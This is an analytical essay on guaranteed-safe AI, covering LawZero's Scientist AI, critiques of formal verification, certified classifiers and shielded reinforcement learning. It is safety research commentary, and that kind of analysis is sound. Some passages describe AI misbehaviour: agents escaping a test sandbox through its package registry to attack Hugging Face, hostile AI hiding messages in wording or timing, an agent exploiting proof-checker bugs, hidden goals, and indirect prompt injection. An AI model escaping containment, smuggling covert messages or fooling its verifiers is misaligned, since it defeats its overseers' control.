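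LawZero then trains a neural network, the Predictor, to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that a perfect reasoner would reach from a given set of starting assumptions and the data. The Predictor can answer at once or reason through intermediate statements suggested by a second component, the Explainer. Suppose its quick estimate for a mathematical conjecture is 40%. The Explainer proposes a lemma, and the Predictor gives it an 80% chance of being true. If the conjecture is 95% likely when the lemma holds and 10% likely when it doesn't, the slower estimate is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 78%. Training penalises such differences between quick and slower estimates, and people can inspect the chain of statements.

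Training never rewards the Predictor for what happens as a result of its answers. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains why with the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and wants to forecast the result correctly. He can predict that Brazil will lose and then throw the game. A Predictor that learned from the effects of its own forecasts might similarly learn to make them come true, so the design has the Predictor learn only from a fixed dataset.

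The Predictor also acts as the guardrail. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin, and the Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would. Before the system releases this answer, the Predictor estimates how likely the release is to cause harm and how likely the same harm would be if the system gave no answer. If these estimates were 30% and 1%, the release would multiply the odds of harm by about 42. When the increase exceeds a set threshold, the system withholds the answer. The same test can block another AI's actions.

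Much of this design agrees with the bitter lesson. Bengio and colleagues argue that, with enough computation, the Predictor's estimates converge on the posterior for anything observable, and it becomes vanishingly rare for the Predictor to be confident when the posterior doesn't justify it. Nobody has to write down a theory of space, objects or agents. The division between facts and claims still has some hand-built structure, but that structure is the same for every subject. The paper sets requirements for sorting facts from claims but doesn't provide a finished algorithm.

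The ban on rewards for consequences may be a greater handicap. It excludes the kind of learning Sutton recommended, in which a robot tries to sit on something and corrects itself. The Predictor can learn from new observations only when they are added to the dataset for a later round of training. Experiments are needed to show whether a Predictor trained this way can keep up with AI that learns by acting.

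### What Scientist AI gives up

An ideal gatekeeper proves something about each action. The main theorem in Bengio and colleagues is about training instead, and limits the probability that it produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

The definition of *R* groups all possible Predictors by their score on the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training favours some over others, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 50, the probability of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in 20,000.

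They expect *R* to be tiny because the harms they have in mind need many coordinated errors. If a plot required 20 separate underestimates of risk, and each independently had an even chance of occurring, all 20 would occur about once in a million tries. But a hidden goal could cause all of these errors, and then they would not be independent. The theorem therefore relies on *C* staying small even if training happens to favour networks with hidden goals. Bengio and colleagues argue that it will, since no training signal rewards consequences, but this is a plausibility argument, not a measurement. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee", and proposes experiments to test them.

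The theorem also defines danger relative to the posterior rather than the real world. More computation brings the Predictor closer to the posterior, but the posterior itself will underestimate a hazard if the data contain too little information about it. The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes of this kind. It also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, hostile inputs or the safety of agents built on the Predictor. For a water company or an airline, honest mistakes are a large part of what a guarantee is supposed to prevent.

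In the written model, the engineers' range for the tank excluded a demand of 1, whereas a learned model would probably have given it some small probability. But anyone could read the engineers' range and ask what would happen if a main closed. A false assumption inside a neural network is harder to find. The Explainer's statements help, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the network might contain beliefs that the statements never express.

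LawZero says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, because the honesty that makes the Predictor useful also makes sustained deception unlikely. This is a reasonable claim about training the Predictor, but the whole system still gives up some usefulness for safety whenever the guardrail refuses a harmless request. The guardrail is also expensive. Bengio told reporters that it must be at least as smart as the AI it watches, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. Unlike a small proof checker, it therefore has to be trained on the scale of the leading models.

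LawZero has begun to raise money and computing power. In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing power from Nvidia, and BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the two governments' C$300 million will partly pay for computing infrastructure. LawZero is due to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Until then, the claim that this design can compete rests on theory.

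### Should safety improve with computation?

In *The Sweet Lesson* (2025), Jesse Hoogland applied Sutton's argument to safety research and argued that solutions to AI safety should also get better with more computation. His candidates included Scientist AI and debate, in which longer arguments between AI assistants are supposed to give a judge more confidence that the answers are honest. Brown (2025) presented a similar view in *High-Compute Alignment & Control* on behalf of a colleague, McAleer. On this view, deception becomes more worrying as developers put more computation into reinforcement learning, and a simpler model may be an inadequate monitor because an advanced AI could appear aligned only when doing so suited it.

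Hoogland's condition is that the ideal limit of the method must itself be safe. A comment beneath *The Sweet Lesson* illustrates why, using the example of training on human feedback. As a model optimises against a learned measure of human approval, its score keeps rising, but it eventually gets worse at doing what people wanted. A larger reward model narrows the gap between the score and what people wanted. Using more computation on the wrong part of a system can therefore make it less safe.

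Proof search that uses a hand-written model meets Hoogland's condition if the model is sound. With more computation, the system finds proofs it had missed, so it refuses fewer safe actions and still never approves one that is unsafe under the model. The improvement stops when the only refusals left are those the model requires, as at an inflow of 7. Scientist AI has no such ceiling on what it can learn, but more computation brings it closer to the posterior, which is safe only if the data and starting assumptions are good enough for the system to recognise the danger.

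## Why do critics expect these designs to lose?

Several critics of guaranteed-safe AI approve of formal verification. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, maintains Hypothesis, a tool that tests programs on randomly chosen inputs. Roughly a million developers use it. He attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their paper, and could have been a co-author.

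He objects to how much its advocates claim. Tegmark and Omohundro call their approach the only path that guarantees safe, controlled general AI. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark says he wants the laws of physics to make harm impossible. The critics doubt that anyone can meet such a standard for most of what people want AI to do, and they expect that anyone who tries will fall behind.

### What explicit software leaves over

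Hatfield-Dodds thinks that using AI to write formally verified software, instead of building generally capable AI, is uncompetitive. He doesn't expect explicit software to outperform machine learning at the things machine learning does best, though he would gladly use it where it does better. He expects people to keep using neural networks for some jobs, so somebody will still have to deal with the risks of those networks. For example, in speech recognition, one of Sutton's four fields, a company that deployed only verified programs would either go without good transcription or make an exception for it.

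This counts against Tegmark and Omohundro's expectation that the powerful systems people eventually deploy will be ordinary verified programs. In a different talk also titled *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) conjectures that people can extract a larger share of a network's knowledge as networks become more intelligent. If so, the residue would shrink over time. But his evidence comes from AI that writes code with a proof attached, and the hardest part of the residue is work for which nobody can write the specification, such as recognizing the word "seven" in every accent.

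Omohundro defends a different design and answers the charge that it gives up learning. He writes in a comment on Ammann's post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that there is no need to eliminate machine learning. The network can run any computation, because the gatekeeper checks only the proof that comes with each solution. In another comment, Omohundro describes the gatekeeper's rules as precise but coarse safety criteria.

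Tasks that resist formal proof are still a problem for a gatekeeper, though. A network can't produce a proof that it has transcribed a sentence correctly, so a gatekeeper that requires one will never release a transcript. A coarser rule, such as requiring plain text under a certain length, would let the transcript through but wouldn't guarantee that it is correct. Coarse rules work well when the feared harm is easy to describe, such as an overflow or a collision.

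The gate must also cover every way out. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) discusses a case from July 2026, when agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model left a test environment and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment, but the agents got out through its package registry, the one component with limited internet access, and the monitor did not cover that route. If engineers can list all the routes, they can check each one. Otherwise, they need a separate proof that nothing bypasses the gate. Omohundro's side can fairly reply that nobody had proved that sandbox secure, so its failure is evidence against testing.

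### Tools and agents

Some proposed AIs would only answer questions or produce designs, and people would decide what to do with the output. Hatfield-Dodds thinks such "tool AI" is unstable. Once somebody releases a tool, somebody else will ask it which action would be best and have it write the answer as a series of commands for a robot. They then need to add only a for-loop, code that repeatedly feeds the results back and asks again, to turn the tool into an agent.

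People have a strong reason to add a loop in which the AI acts and learns from the results. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues that agents are more useful than tools because they don't have to wait for a person to act on their advice. He also argues that they learn better because they can choose what to examine and what to try next. If he is right, Scientist AI will be at a disadvantage against rivals that learn this way, because it never learns from the consequences of its answers.

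Omohundro accepts that a tool easily becomes an agent, but he replies that people don't need AI with goals of its own. This is because, he argues, an AI that accepts only formally stated problems and returns solutions with proofs can solve any problem people want solved. This claim is much too strong, since most problems people bring to AI have no formal statement.

The gated design withstands this argument better because the gate works the same way for an agent as for a tool. If somebody puts the water-tank AI in a loop that issues a command every minute, all 1,440 commands in a day still have to pass the check, and an inflow of 8 is still not allowed. So the argument is much weaker against designs that check each action than against designs that rely on the AI never acting.

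An agent that must have each action checked by a verifier is still at a disadvantage. If each check took one second, an agent that needed 10,000 small actions to finish a job would spend nearly three hours waiting. It also couldn't learn by trying actions the verifier can't clear. An owner who finds these limits annoying can remove the verifier about as easily as he added the loop.

Omohundro proposes putting gates on infrastructure, where an AI's owner can't remove them. He says governments could regulate powerful AI more easily if it needed trillion-dollar data centres, but he points to small models whose strong results in mathematics suggest that an AI running on a phone might be able to do harm. He also doubts that punishment would deter people, because they could release harmful agents anonymously. A gate on a power station protects it from everybody's agents without requiring any AI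 developer to accept a slower product. The greater usefulness of agents is a reason to build such gates, though they protect only the places that have them.

### The missing examples

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* also answers Andrew Dickson, who wrote *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. According to Dickson, a proof that a drone can't crash, or that a DNA synthesiser can't make smallpox, would be worth a lot of money even without any new danger from AI. If such proofs were remotely practical, he argues, several examples would come to mind, but he knows of none for any engineered system used in the physical world.

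Dickson examines a possible counterexample. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Their guarantee covered bugs in the program, but not the landing or a defective transistor in the computer. He notes that about half of all Mars missions have failed, and cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

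Omohundro concedes that the rarity of formal methods is some evidence that they are hard to use. He expects this to change because stronger adversaries will increase the need for proofs and AI will make them easier to produce. He also blames his own profession. In 1979, three computer scientists argued in a well-known paper that ease of formal verification should not dominate programming language design, and he thinks this set the field back by decades.

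He adds that engineers don't have to verify existing systems, because they can design new ones with a proof in mind. Kang and Kim support him. Turing's undecidability theorem implies that no single procedure can sort all programs into safe and unsafe, but engineers can still prove that a particular program is safe. Kang and Kim recommend building any system that contains an agent so that the proof exists before deployment.

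These replies explain the shortage of verified software better than the shortage of verified drones. A drone maker lacks a trustworthy model of gusts, wear and birds, and making proofs easier to produce doesn't provide one. Dickson says that AI has helped mostly with proving theorems, whereas experts have spent millions of hours modelling things like human biology and are still far from having models good enough for a guarantee.

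Dickson's standard is too strict, however. Every proof about a physical system relies on a model's assumptions, so no example could meet a standard that rules them out. Railways and aircraft makers, among others, already use proofs about good models of limited systems. His argument is sound against a promise that a drone will never hurt anyone, but it is weaker against a promise that the drone will keep its distance from other aircraft as long as its engines work and the wind stays below a stated speed.

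In the comments on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called guaranteed-safe AI "vaporware", a product that its makers announce but never deliver, and asked for a demonstration project. Another commenter thought this unfair, since Dalrymple and colleagues' paper was less than a year old and ARIA and others were funding projects that would serve as tests. That was a reasonable defence in early 2025, but it weakens with each year that passes without a demonstration. One proposed bet on the question concerned a mechanical lock, which is much simpler than a drone. The sceptic would win unless, by the end of 2026, somebody had designed a lock, proved that it could not be mechanically picked, and manufactured at least three consistent copies.

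### DNA synthesis

How hard it is to prove a DNA synthesiser safe depends on exactly what has to be proved. These machines build DNA from a sequence the user supplies, so a terrorist or a rogue AI might use one to make a virus. Tegmark and Omohundro want them to require a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean a proof that each sequence is safe for humans, which he said would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists don't yet know what all human DNA does. They recently found RNA in the gut that assembles itself into rectangles, and they have little idea what it is for.

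Dickson reached a similar conclusion by considering what a simulation would need. He says that predicting exactly how a new virus affects people would require simulating years of activity in a body of some 36 trillion cells. One of the most advanced cell simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes of activity in a single, deliberately minimal cell.

Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had never proposed an automatic judge of which sequences are safe. They assumed that a body such as a biosafety board would draw up a "whitelist" of approved sequences, and the gatekeeper would only stop the machine from making anything else. Hatfield-Dodds's reading was understandable, because their paper also describes AI that produces only designs "provably safe for humans". But the whitelist is much more practical, because a program that compares a requested sequence with a list is short, and people know how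 to prove such programs correct. It is a harder engineering problem to stop anyone from rewiring the machine to bypass the comparison.

The whitelist is simple, but it blocks almost every possible sequence. A stretch of 100 bases can take 4¹⁰⁰ forms, or about 10⁶⁰, and no board can examine more than a tiny fraction of them. This doesn't affect a factory that makes the same vaccine every day, but it makes the machine almost useless to a laboratory that designs new proteins, because a new design is never on the list. The board could approve designs one at a time, but it would have to rely on the same incomplete knowledge of biology, and a rival laboratory with an ordinary machine would get its DNA sooner.

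Ammann's test of whether a virus's proteins could let it into human cells falls between these extremes. To avoid blocking useful drugs, she suggests stockpiling antibodies against each potential threat and refusing to synthesise a fragment only if no antibody can neutralise it. She offers this as an example of what might become possible. A simpler option is a machine that provably can't make certain known pathogens.

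| Rule for the machine | What people must know first | Harmful DNA it could still make | Harmless DNA it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove each sequence harmless | How any sequence affects the body | None, if the biology is right | Whatever nobody can prove safe |
| Refuse anything that could let a virus into human cells | Which proteins can do this | DNA that causes harm in another way, such as a gene for a toxin | Some gene therapies |
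| Refuse known pathogens | Their sequences | New pathogens | Very little |
| Make only approved sequences | That each approved sequence is safe | Dangerous DNA that somebody assembles from approved pieces | Nearly everything new |

Hatfield-Dodds is right about the rule in the first row, and Omohundro is right about the rule in the last. A biotechnology company whose business depends on new designs would adopt neither rule unless forced to. The known-pathogen rule would be only a small burden on such a company, but it offers no protection against a new virus designed by AI, the danger that prompted the proposal.

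### How much valuable work is left?

Ammann limits her approach quite narrowly. She excludes chatbots and problems that depend on what individual people do, such as negotiating with one person. She makes an exception when people's differences average out. For example, a grid operator can't predict when one household will boil a kettle, but the demand of a million households is fairly regular.

But she also says the approach is meant for AI that may no longer be safe to interact with directly, partly because it might model and exploit human psychology. One commenter asked how anyone could write a sound overapproximation of human psychology. If the plan was to use such AI only on tasks with formally verifiable answers, he wanted an estimate of their share of economically valuable work. The commenter was probably Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind. He mentions having done part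 of a PhD in program synthesis, and *Rohin Shah*, a profile from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, says Shah began his PhD in that subject.

Ammann argues in her post that many narrow applications can add up, but she gives no figure. The number required could be large. If each application covered a thousandth of the valuable work, it would take 300 of them to cover 30%. The remainder would probably include much of teaching, selling, management and law, which consist largely of dealing with particular people. A small share wouldn't undermine the narrow claim, but it would nearly defeat the broad one, because customers who want a general assistant will get one from somebody else.

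Ammann proposes limiting what an AI that might manipulate its users can communicate by requiring it to prove both that its solution is correct and that no other solution exists. The AI can then only give the answer or withhold it, so it conveys at most one bit of information and cannot hide a message in its choice of wording. One commenter pointed out that if people can safely receive *N* bits from a hostile AI, they can consult it *N* times, but nobody knows a good value for *N*. The time an answer takes could also carry a message.

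Few useful problems have only one solution. If 1,024 delivery schedules all meet a company's requirements, an AI can convey up to 10 bits of information by choosing one. Ammann would accept a limit on this information instead of requiring a single solution. The proposal looks workable for factorising numbers or optimising a schedule, but it is hopeless for writing a legal brief, which might be acceptable in countless wordings.

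Software raises a similar difficulty. Proving that a program can't harm anything else requires knowledge of everything it might touch, whereas proving that it resists attack concerns only the program itself. An ordinary request to a distant database could trigger an undiscovered bug. A comment on the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues points out that caution in the world model doesn't help, because the verifier has to reject all code unless the model can distinguish safe code from code that exploits an unknown flaw.

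Hatfield-Dodds is frustrated that advocates describe the approach as suited to closed, well-understood domains when discussing its feasibility, but as necessary for current or near-future AI when discussing why it matters. He grants that different people often make these two claims. The complaint is fair against anyone who supports the broad claim with evidence for the narrow one, such as a formally verified grid controller.

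Some researchers have looked for a mathematical limit on verification. In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all safe behaviours above a certain complexity, measured by the length of the shortest program that can print a description of the behaviour. His theorem proves only that, above some threshold, the verifier cannot prove both that a behaviour is safe and that it is that complex. It can still prove safety alone. For example, it can confirm that an inflow is at most 7, however complicated the rest of the record is. The serious limits on verification come from what people can model and specify.

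### When does a proof apply to the deployed system?

Kang and Kim list four conditions that must hold before a proof of safety guarantees that the deployed system is safe, none of which the proof itself establishes. The verifier must accept only valid proofs, and the logical theory it uses must be free of contradictions. The formal definition of safety must capture what people mean by the word, and the formal description of the system must match the system actually deployed.

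Recent experience suggests that the condition on the verifier matters in practice. Lean is one of the most widely used proof languages, and its kernel, the small program that checks each proof, has had several bugs that let invalid proofs through. OpenAI's models helped find these bugs, and Lean's developers fixed them. In one case an OpenAI agent turned a bug into two separate ways of proving a false statement, from which a prover can derive anything. An AI trying to get past a gatekeeper would have a strong incentive to look for another such bug, so it would be wise to check important proofs with a second, independent verifier.

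A contradiction in the theory is a less likely problem. Gödel showed that no consistent theory containing enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so some doubt always remains, but mathematicians accept the same doubt in their own work.

Ordinary engineering goes wrong on the last two conditions. The water tank flooded because its description of demand was wrong. Its definition of safety would also be wrong if households needed the tank never to run dry. Kang and Kim stress that mathematicians can treat most of these conditions as shared background, whereas in security an adversary keeps testing whether the description matches the deployed system.

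Dickson also argues that someone who receives a proof about a machine has to know that it describes the machine in front of them, with no hidden back door or manufacturing fault. This is even harder to establish for a chatbot accessed over the internet. Ammann answers in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that cryptographic authentication can tie a certificate to a specified system, and that special hardware could support this, though she accepts that people would then have to trust the hardware. Dickson expects that the whole arrangement would need continuous physical inspection, which leading AI companies are unlikely to allow.

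Hatfield-Dodds concludes that the design has moved the problem without solving it. He would rather researchers spent the time on threat modelling, asking directly what might go wrong and why. He also calls the plans for monitoring a running system excellent, but says they would be pointless if people really believed they had a guarantee. He overlooks that a guarantee rests on assumptions, which monitoring can test.

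Moving the problem has some value, too. A commenter who works on guaranteed-safe AI argues that proofs about each component confine the remaining errors to the gap between the world and the model and the gap between the world and the specification. This makes auditing easier because auditors know where to look. The same commenter thinks "guaranteed-safe" is a misnomer for one imperfect layer of protection among several.

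### Being twelve months behind

All this modelling, specifying and auditing takes time, and critics expect the same delay to leave these designs further behind as AI improves faster. Suppose the length of task AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, doubles every four months. A design twelve months behind has missed three doublings, so it can complete tasks only one eighth (1/2³) as long as the leader's. In general, a design *L* months behind can complete tasks 2^(−*L*/*D*) times as long as the leader's, where *D* is the doubling time in months.

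| Doubling time | 6 months behind | 12 months behind | 24 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 35% | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| 8 months | 59% | 35% | 12.5% |
| 12 months | 71% | 50% | 25% |

If the leading system can do 16-hour tasks today, the delayed one, which is a year behind, can do 2-hour tasks. A year later the leading system can do 128-hour tasks and the delayed one 16-hour tasks. The ratio is still one eighth, but the gap has grown from 14 hours to 112. A customer who wants the system that can do the longest tasks has a stronger reason to switch to the leading one each year, even though the delay hasn't changed.

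The argument holds only if the trend continues and the delay recurs with every generation of AI. The second premise is doubtful for gated designs. If a gatekeeper's proof doesn't depend on any assumptions about the AI behind it, as in *Containment Verification*, the developer can install next year's AI behind the same gate immediately. The delay then applies almost only to new fields, where people have to write a new model of the domain.

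Guaranteed systems could also start level with the leader and fall behind. Suppose the length of task they can handle doubles every six months, because modelling is slower than training, while the leader's doubles every four. After two years, they handle tasks a quarter as long as the leader's and are eight months behind. After four years, they handle tasks one sixteenth as long and are sixteen months behind. Sutton's forecast would suggest this outcome for any design in which hand-built structure is the bottleneck.

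The argument also assumes that customers pay for the ability to do longer tasks, but they often have a fixed job. If the job takes 2 hours, the delayed system in the example can already do it, and the leader's ability to work for 16 hours doesn't help. If it takes 16 hours, the customer has to wait a year for the delayed system to be able to do it. Task length hardly matters for controlling a water tank.

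For such jobs, the remaining consideration is the cost of failure. Suppose that automating a job saves £1,000 per run, but an unrestricted system causes a £20 million accident once in 10,000 runs. A guaranteed system prevents these accidents but saves only £900 per run. The accidents cost an average of £2,000 per run, so the unrestricted system loses money and the guaranteed one is better. It stays better until the accident rate falls below one in 200,000, where the average loss equals the £100 that the guarantee costs. A "good enough" system therefore wins when the job is fixed and accidents are expensive, but it can lose that advantage if unrestricted systems become reliable enough.

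This calculation assumes that the customer knows the accident rate and pays for the accident. If the damage falls on other people, he compares £1,000 with £900 and buys the unrestricted system. Windows on Theory points out that institutions are slow and that technical safety work also takes time. Developers who wait for customers to demand guarantees may therefore start too late to supply them.

Being good enough doesn't help a system whose value depends on being ahead of its rivals. A trading firm with the second-best forecasts may lose money on every trade. If a laboratory uses its AI to build the next one, a twelve-month delay may grow. Defence against hackers is an exception, because a system with a valid proof doesn't have to be as clever as its attacker, as long as the proof covers the attack. Companies that build general AI compete to offer the most capable system, so they have little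 reason to accept a less capable one unless a law or an agreement holds back their rivals.

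## How much performance do guarantees cost today?

The guarantee's cost of £100 a run in the last example was invented, but researchers have measured how guarantees affect performance in image classifiers, reinforcement learning, language-model agents and conventional software. The results range from a certified classifier that gets nearly twice as many ordinary images wrong as its uncertified counterpart to a verified program that runs three times as fast as the unverified one it replaced.

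These performance losses come from conservative models and immature tools. A conservative model makes the verifier reject harmless actions, such as the inflow of 8 to the water tank, and even a perfect verifier with unlimited time would reject them. Better algorithms, more computation or more engineering could remove the losses caused by immature tools. If Sutton's forecast is right, conservative models are the main threat to guaranteed systems, because growing computation should shrink the other losses.

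### Image classifiers

An image classifier can change its answer when someone alters the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers who verify neural networks try to prove that no such alteration exists for a given image. Most guaranteed-safe designs require something easier, because their verifier checks only what the learned component proposes and doesn't analyze the component itself. The results for classifiers therefore show how much performance a design preserves by checking a network's proposals instead of verifying the network.

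A common test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as aeroplanes and frogs. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. At a perturbation size of 2/255, an attacker may raise or lower each number by up to 2.

Researchers report three scores:

- Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly.
- Empirically robust accuracy is the share it still gets right after an attack program has searched for a harmful alteration.
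- Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier proves that the answer is right and that no permitted alteration changes it.

Certified accuracy can't be higher than empirically robust accuracy, because a proof covers every attack. An image that survives the attack but has no proof may be safe, or it may have a weakness that the attack missed.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) compares two networks with the same seven-layer design. The "teacher" was trained on attacked images, the usual way to make a network hard to fool. It classified 88.67% of ordinary images correctly and 72.41% under attack, but a verifier given 1,000 seconds per image failed to certify any of the first ten. The "student" was trained to match the teacher's answers, even on attacked images, and to keep its own worst case within provable limits.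 It classified 79.21% of ordinary images correctly and 68.39% under attack, and 65.08% were certified, meaning that its correct answer was proven to hold under attack. The student therefore got about 21 in every 100 ordinary images wrong, compared with the teacher's 11.

The student loses accuracy because its training calculates the worst case with interval bound propagation. This method replaces each number in the network with a range that is sure to contain it, but ignores how the numbers depend on one another. Suppose two neurons pass on the same value, between 0 and 1, and another neuron subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1. Errors like this grow from layer to layer, so training the network to keep its ranges narrow rules out many configurations that would help it tell frogs from aeroplanes.

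Better training has recovered much of the loss. A network trained with ranges alone scores 67.49% on ordinary images and 55.99% certified, about 12 and 9 points below the student. Oddly, tighter ranges don't help, apparently because they make the training objective harder to optimise. But progress has slowed. On CIFAR-10 and a harder set of photographs, Melis and colleagues beat the best earlier certified scores for networks of this type by only 0.37 points on average. They also found that giving the ranges less weight in training raises standard accuracy, but certified accuracy collapses if the weight falls too far.

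*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between verification programs and includes a slightly higher certified score. Kaulen contributed a network that scores 83.54% on ordinary images and has a certified score of 66.04% at the same perturbation size. The verifier ran out of time on another 6.58% of the test images, so a perfect verifier would have certified between 66.04% and 72.62%.

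Kaulen also trained a wider version, which was more accurate on ordinary images (85.37%), but its certified accuracy fell to 60.28% because the verifier ran out of time on 14.33% of the images. The share of images on which it is robust could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%, so nobody can tell from these figures which network is more robust. Across six networks, the verifier failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 tasks within 1,000 seconds each, and spent about 35 days of running time on those unfinished tasks.

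At a perturbation size of 8/255, the student's standard accuracy is 53.69%, almost 20 points below the teacher's 73.55%. A better verifier would hardly help this student, since it withstands attack on 36.69% of images and is already proven robust on 35.84%. But a perfect verifier would make the student unnecessary, because it could certify the teacher directly with no loss of standard accuracy. The teacher could be certified on up to 41.99% of images, the share on which it withstands attack.

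In principle, then, the gap between teacher and student comes entirely from the tools, but it may still be permanent. Exact verification of these networks is NP-hard, and every known method can take exponentially longer as the network grows. A steady fall in the price of computation may not be enough to keep up.

### Is scale closing the gap?

The largest network in the 2026 contest was VGGNet16, a 2014 image classifier with 138 million parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, is more than a thousand times larger. The 18 problems for VGGNet16 ranged from altering a single pixel to altering the whole image. The contest also included an image generator with up to 68 million parameters and a network with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. A network's inclusion doesn't mean that a tool proved every property.

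Many of the other networks were tiny. Some, which advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions, have about 13,000 parameters each. Two others are vision transformers, which share their basic architecture with today's language models. They have at most 76,000 parameters because their designers cut them down to two or three layers to make verification feasible. They classify only about 60% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly.

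The tools are good at problems of this size. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A deliberately simple program that Kaulen entered as a baseline settled 1,551. The best tools use graphics processors to split a problem into many cases and bound them in parallel, so they do benefit from computation. Vibecheck, which came second with 3,108, was largely the work of an AI coding assistant over two months.

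The contest also shows a weakness in the guarantees. The organisers counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Tools don't yet have to supply a proof when they declare a network safe, and Ladner and colleagues describe requiring one as a long-term goal. Until then, anyone relying on the verdict must trust a large, complicated program instead of a small proof checker.

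Developers can avoid most of this difficulty by building the network so that no layer can magnify a change to its input. A network's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change. To prove that a two-way classifier's answer is stable, developers only need to divide the score's distance from the dividing line by this constant. If the constant is 1 and the score is 0.3 above the line, no change smaller than 0.3 can alter the answer. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, SortNet, a network of this kind, reaches 54.84% standard and 40.39% certified accuracy, beating the student on both. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes such methods as the unquestioned leaders at this perturbation size.

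*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this approach to two billion parameters and tested it on ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection of photographs. It measures an alteration by its Euclidean size, so its results aren't comparable with the ones above. On a 224-by-224 colour image with pixel values between 0 and 1, a radius of 1 lets an attacker shift every value by about two-thirds of one brightness level, or take a single value from its minimum to its maximum. The two-billion-parameter network reached 41.0% standard accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at this radius, compared with 18.8% and 14.2% for an earlier network with 51 million parameters.

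Hu and colleagues trained another network, also with two billion parameters, for a radius about one-seventh as large. It reached 57.0% standard accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy. Training for the larger radius therefore lowered standard accuracy by 16 points.

In a smaller experiment with 400 ImageNet categories, they made the network four times as wide, which takes roughly sixteen times as many parameters. Standard accuracy rose from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%, so the gap between them grew from 17.6 to 21.7 points. On CIFAR-10, a larger network had lower certified accuracy at the largest radius until they added synthetic training images.

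These results count against the strongest reading of the bitter lesson, since a network with a hand-built constraint kept improving as it grew. But they don't show that the gap is closing, because certified accuracy rises more slowly with scale than the network's accuracy on ordinary images, and unrestricted networks also improve with scale.

### Shielded reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. Alshiekh and colleagues, who introduced the shield in the earlier water-tank example, showed that it can be placed before the learner, to give it a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the learner, to replace its chosen action only when it is unsafe. Either way, the learner never carries out an action that the shield's model forbids.

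*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) found that shielding, which blocks unsafe actions, sped up learning in experiments with agents that could see only part of their surroundings. The shielded agents were also the only ones that never broke the safety rule. Shielding probably sped up learning because rewards were rare in these tests, and an agent that keeps ending up in disaster seldom gets far enough to earn one. In some tests, giving agents an estimate of their true situation instead of raw observations also improved learning.

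In the same experiments, the researchers also removed the shield after training had begun. When they phased it out gradually, the agents kept performing about as well as shielded ones. This suggests that shields can serve as temporary training aids, but the guarantee no longer holds once the shield is removed.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* compared unshielded training with shields that tolerate different levels of risk, averaging five runs per setting. In the environment with an opponent, the shield guarded against the opponent's worst-case behavior. This let the agent focus on its task, because it didn't have to learn to avoid the opponent by being caught repeatedly.

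So a shield can help training. But these experiments barely test how much performance is lost when the model is conservative, because the shield's model comes from the grid world's own program and has no uncertainty beyond what the game contains. A grid world with known rules can't reproduce a loss like the water tank's two units of inflow, which were lost because nobody knew the exact demand.

Some loss of reward remains even with a perfect model. Suppose a ten-step route past the lava carries a 1% risk of slipping in, and a safe route takes 14 steps. A shield that allows at most a 0.5% risk will make the agent take the safe route, which is 40% longer, on every trip. The extra steps result from the specification the owner chose, not from a fault in the shield.

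Computing the shield is a separate problem because the number of states can grow quickly. The tank's safety game had 602 states, and adding ten yes-or-no facts about the surroundings could multiply that by 1,024, to more than 600,000. Developers can do this calculation before training, but its size still limits how detailed the model can be, and a shield built from a coarser model blocks more actions.

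### Language-model agents

An agent that reads emails or web pages may encounter text that an attacker planted to take control of it, such as an instruction to forward the user's files. This attack is called indirect prompt injection. Developers can train a model to ignore such text, but they can't prove that it always will.

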